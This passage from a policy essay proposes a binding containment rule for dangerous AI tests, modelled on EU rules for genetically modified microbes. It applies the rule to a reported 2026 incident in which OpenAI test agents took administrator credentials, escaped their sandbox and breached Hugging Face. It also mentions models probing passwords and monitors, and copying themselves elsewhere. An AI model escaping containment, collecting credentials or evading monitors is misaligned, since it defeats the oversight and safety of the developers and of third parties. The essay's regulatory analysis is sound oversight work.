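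Penalties should not depend on whether a model is released. Kwon and Casper criticise the proposed US federal AI law because it could be enforced only against externally released systems. A new rule could make it an infringement to start a dangerous test without the required check, or to continue one while an alert is unresolved. The regulator could then fine the developer and order the test to stop, even if the model was never released.

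### The comparison with genetically modified microbes

The EU already regulates some laboratory work before any product exists. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, such as growing, storing or destroying them behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. It imposes duties from a laboratory's first experiment, even if the laboratory never sells anything. A separate directive covers deliberate release and placing on the market.

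The laboratory must assess the work and put it in one of four risk classes, each with a matching level of containment. If the laboratory is unsure which class applies, it must normally use the stricter measures. The last column of the table shows how a similar scale might work for AI.

| Class and risk | What the laboratory does first | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, none or negligible | Notifies the authority when it first uses the premises, then keeps its risk assessments | A model without tools sorts invented emails |
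| 2, low | Notifies the authority, and may have to wait if the premises are new to such work | An agent uses tools offline with its usual safeguards |
| 3, moderate | Obtains consent | A highly capable agent attacks invented targets offline with relaxed safeguards |
| 4, high | Obtains consent | The same agent has access to the internet |

Laboratories must also report accidents to the authority immediately and reassess the risk if they learn something new. If a failure could seriously endanger people or the environment outside the laboratory, they need an emergency plan before they start. The authority inspects the laboratories. Together, these duties resemble the rule that the AI companies and regulators have been proposing in parts, except that the laboratories' duties are binding.

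The comparison with genetically modified microbes is less helpful on classification. A biologist can often estimate the risk of a modified microbe from the original organism and the genes added to it, but an AI developer may discover a dangerous ability only during the test that the classification is supposed to govern. An AI model, unlike a microbe, may also look for passwords or work out how a monitor operates. A barrier that held against last year's model may fail against this year's, so an AI laboratory would need new checks more often than a biology laboratory.

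The directive allows the authority up to 90 days to decide on the riskier classes in new premises, or 45 days if the premises already have approval. AI developers change their models between tests, sometimes daily, so requiring consent for each test would be unworkable. They could instead get consent for a test environment and a range of models, then repeat the check when a model exceeds that range. The directive also relies on national authorities that can inspect local premises, but developers can move an AI test to a data centre in another country within hours.

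AI is easier to contain than a microbe in one respect. A developer can stop an agent that still runs on the developer's servers, but nobody can recall a microbe that has spread through a river. The developer would lose this advantage if the model copied itself elsewhere, and stopping an agent does not recover data it has already published.

### The rule applied to the Hugging Face test

Suppose a rule made up of these parts had been in force in 2026, with a 24-hour deadline for first notices like the one in the EU's cybersecurity directive. ExploitGym would have been in the third class, because it gave highly capable agents tools and relaxed safeguards but no direct internet access. The rule would have covered the research prototype as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, because it would apply whether or not a model had been released.

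| Stage | What the rule would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | A safety case, an outside check of the sandbox and the regulator's consent for this type of test | OpenAI chose the settings and ran the test itself |
| 26 and 27 June | Stop after agents obtain administrator credentials, and report a near miss | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop |
| 7 July | Resume only after a new check of the package store and the tasks | OpenAI resumed after limiting what agents could do with the store |
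| The escape | An alert within 30 minutes, and a pause within another 30 unless the alert is false | The last agents remained active until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| The next 24 hours | Notices to the regulator and to every affected organisation that OpenAI can identify | OpenAI identified its models on 20 July and told the Commission within about a day |
| Afterwards | Preserved records, an outside investigation and a new check before restarting | Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which published its own report in August |

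The duties in June would probably have mattered most. OpenAI would have had to stop before the evaluation that led to the intrusion and explain why the repaired package store was safe. Checking the tasks would also have shown that many had no solution. It is much less certain that the outside checker would have found the unknown flaws in the store.

There is encouraging evidence that monitoring can catch an escape early. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new system, the system raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, so a notice to the regulator would have been due before the breach. OpenAI might not yet have known that Hugging Face was the target, but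 it could have warned the owners of any credentials the agents were collecting.

OpenAI ran this replay itself, already knowing what the attack looked like, so it is weaker evidence than a live test. The September incident is better evidence. Monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this account also comes from OpenAI, and one success does not show how often monitors miss an escape or raise false alarms.

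### Fewer tests, or tests elsewhere

A developer might respond to such a rule by testing less, because each dangerous ability it found would bring more duties. That would reduce safety. Stricter precautions have already disrupted research and testing. OpenAI said in August that tighter security had caused significant delays to frontier research, and many of its jobs were still waiting to move to safer environments. Anthropic suspended outside hacking evaluations of its pre-release models.

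Both companies have since resumed testing, so the delays do not show that containment and evaluation are incompatible. Lawmakers can also reduce the benefit of testing less. The AI Act already requires evaluations of the most capable models on the market, and a containment rule could cover training and internal deployment as well as tests, so that a company that skipped an evaluation would still have to contain the model. Low-risk tests should need little more than a record. Companies could limit disruption during a transition by moving safety research to the new environments first, as OpenAI did.

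Relocation is harder to prevent. If the rule applied only to tests run in the EU or India, an American developer could avoid it by keeping its tests in California. The EU could instead require any company that sells frontier models there to contain its tests everywhere. But inspectors would need the company's cooperation to examine a foreign laboratory, and the rule would not bind a developer that sells no frontier models in the EU.

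Competition between countries adds to this difficulty. Gianmarco Gori told Soares that companies still face strong pressure to move quickly. In an interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen said she was convinced that countries now avoiding AI regulation would soon return to it because of the risk of serious incidents. Until they do, if they do, a European rule would have to work without them. Even an imperfect rule would apply to the largest American developers if they wanted to keep their European customers.

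### Outdated standards and small regulators

Any technical standard for containment will quickly become outdated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded in August that its safety framework was out of date and began rewriting it. A legislature could not revise a statute that quickly.

This is a good argument for keeping technical details out of the statute, but not against a duty to contain tests. The contained-use directive lets the Commission adapt its technical annexes without reopening the whole law. An AI rule could also require developers to have each new model attack its own sandbox under supervision, as both companies now do in some form. The check would become harder to pass as models became more capable.

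Developers may write the detailed standards themselves. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. This body would have the necessary expertise, but its founders would set the rules for their own tests. A regulator should therefore be able to reject or tighten a standard before relying on it.

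The regulator may lack the staff to do so. Virkkunen acknowledged in the same interview that the models have become harder to assess, and that external evaluation takes talent, expertise and time. The EU also has expertise outside the AI Office. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing American, European and Chinese models themselves. That experience would help, although testing a downloaded model is different from inspecting a developer's private test environment.

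A risk scale would reduce the work, because the regulator would need to approve only the most dangerous kinds of test. Accredited outside evaluators could do much of the checking. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the AI Office held on their qualifications and independence. In January the AI Office will ask whether a regulator should grade embedded evaluators, and whether individuals should rotate or observe a waiting period between jobs. Such limits matter because an evaluator who hopes for another contract may hesitate to fail a test environment.

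### Personal data in monitoring records

If an agent opens 500 customer records during an escape, the monitoring transcript may contain a second copy of them. Write-once storage makes this worse, because a name that should not be there is hard to remove. OpenAI's guidelines also let employees apply for access to the original transcripts of a serious incident, which helps internal scrutiny but exposes the data to more people.

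The GDPR does not prevent such records. A company can process personal data when EU or national law requires it to, and the right to erasure does not apply where that legal duty makes keeping the data necessary. A binding rule would give developers a firmer legal basis for keeping records than their own policies do. The rule would need to address sensitive data expressly, because a legal duty alone does not lift the GDPR's prohibition on using such data. A record-keeping duty under American law would not provide this basis in Europe. In India, the DPDP Act will allow a company to keep data for as long as another Indian law requires.

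The rule should still limit what developers collect and how long they keep it. Using invented test data would keep most personal data out of the records. If an agent finds real data, the developer could store the contents separately from the unchangeable log of the agent's actions, restrict who may open them, and delete them once the investigation and any legal claims are over. The log would still show which file the agent opened and when, which is usually what an investigator needs first.
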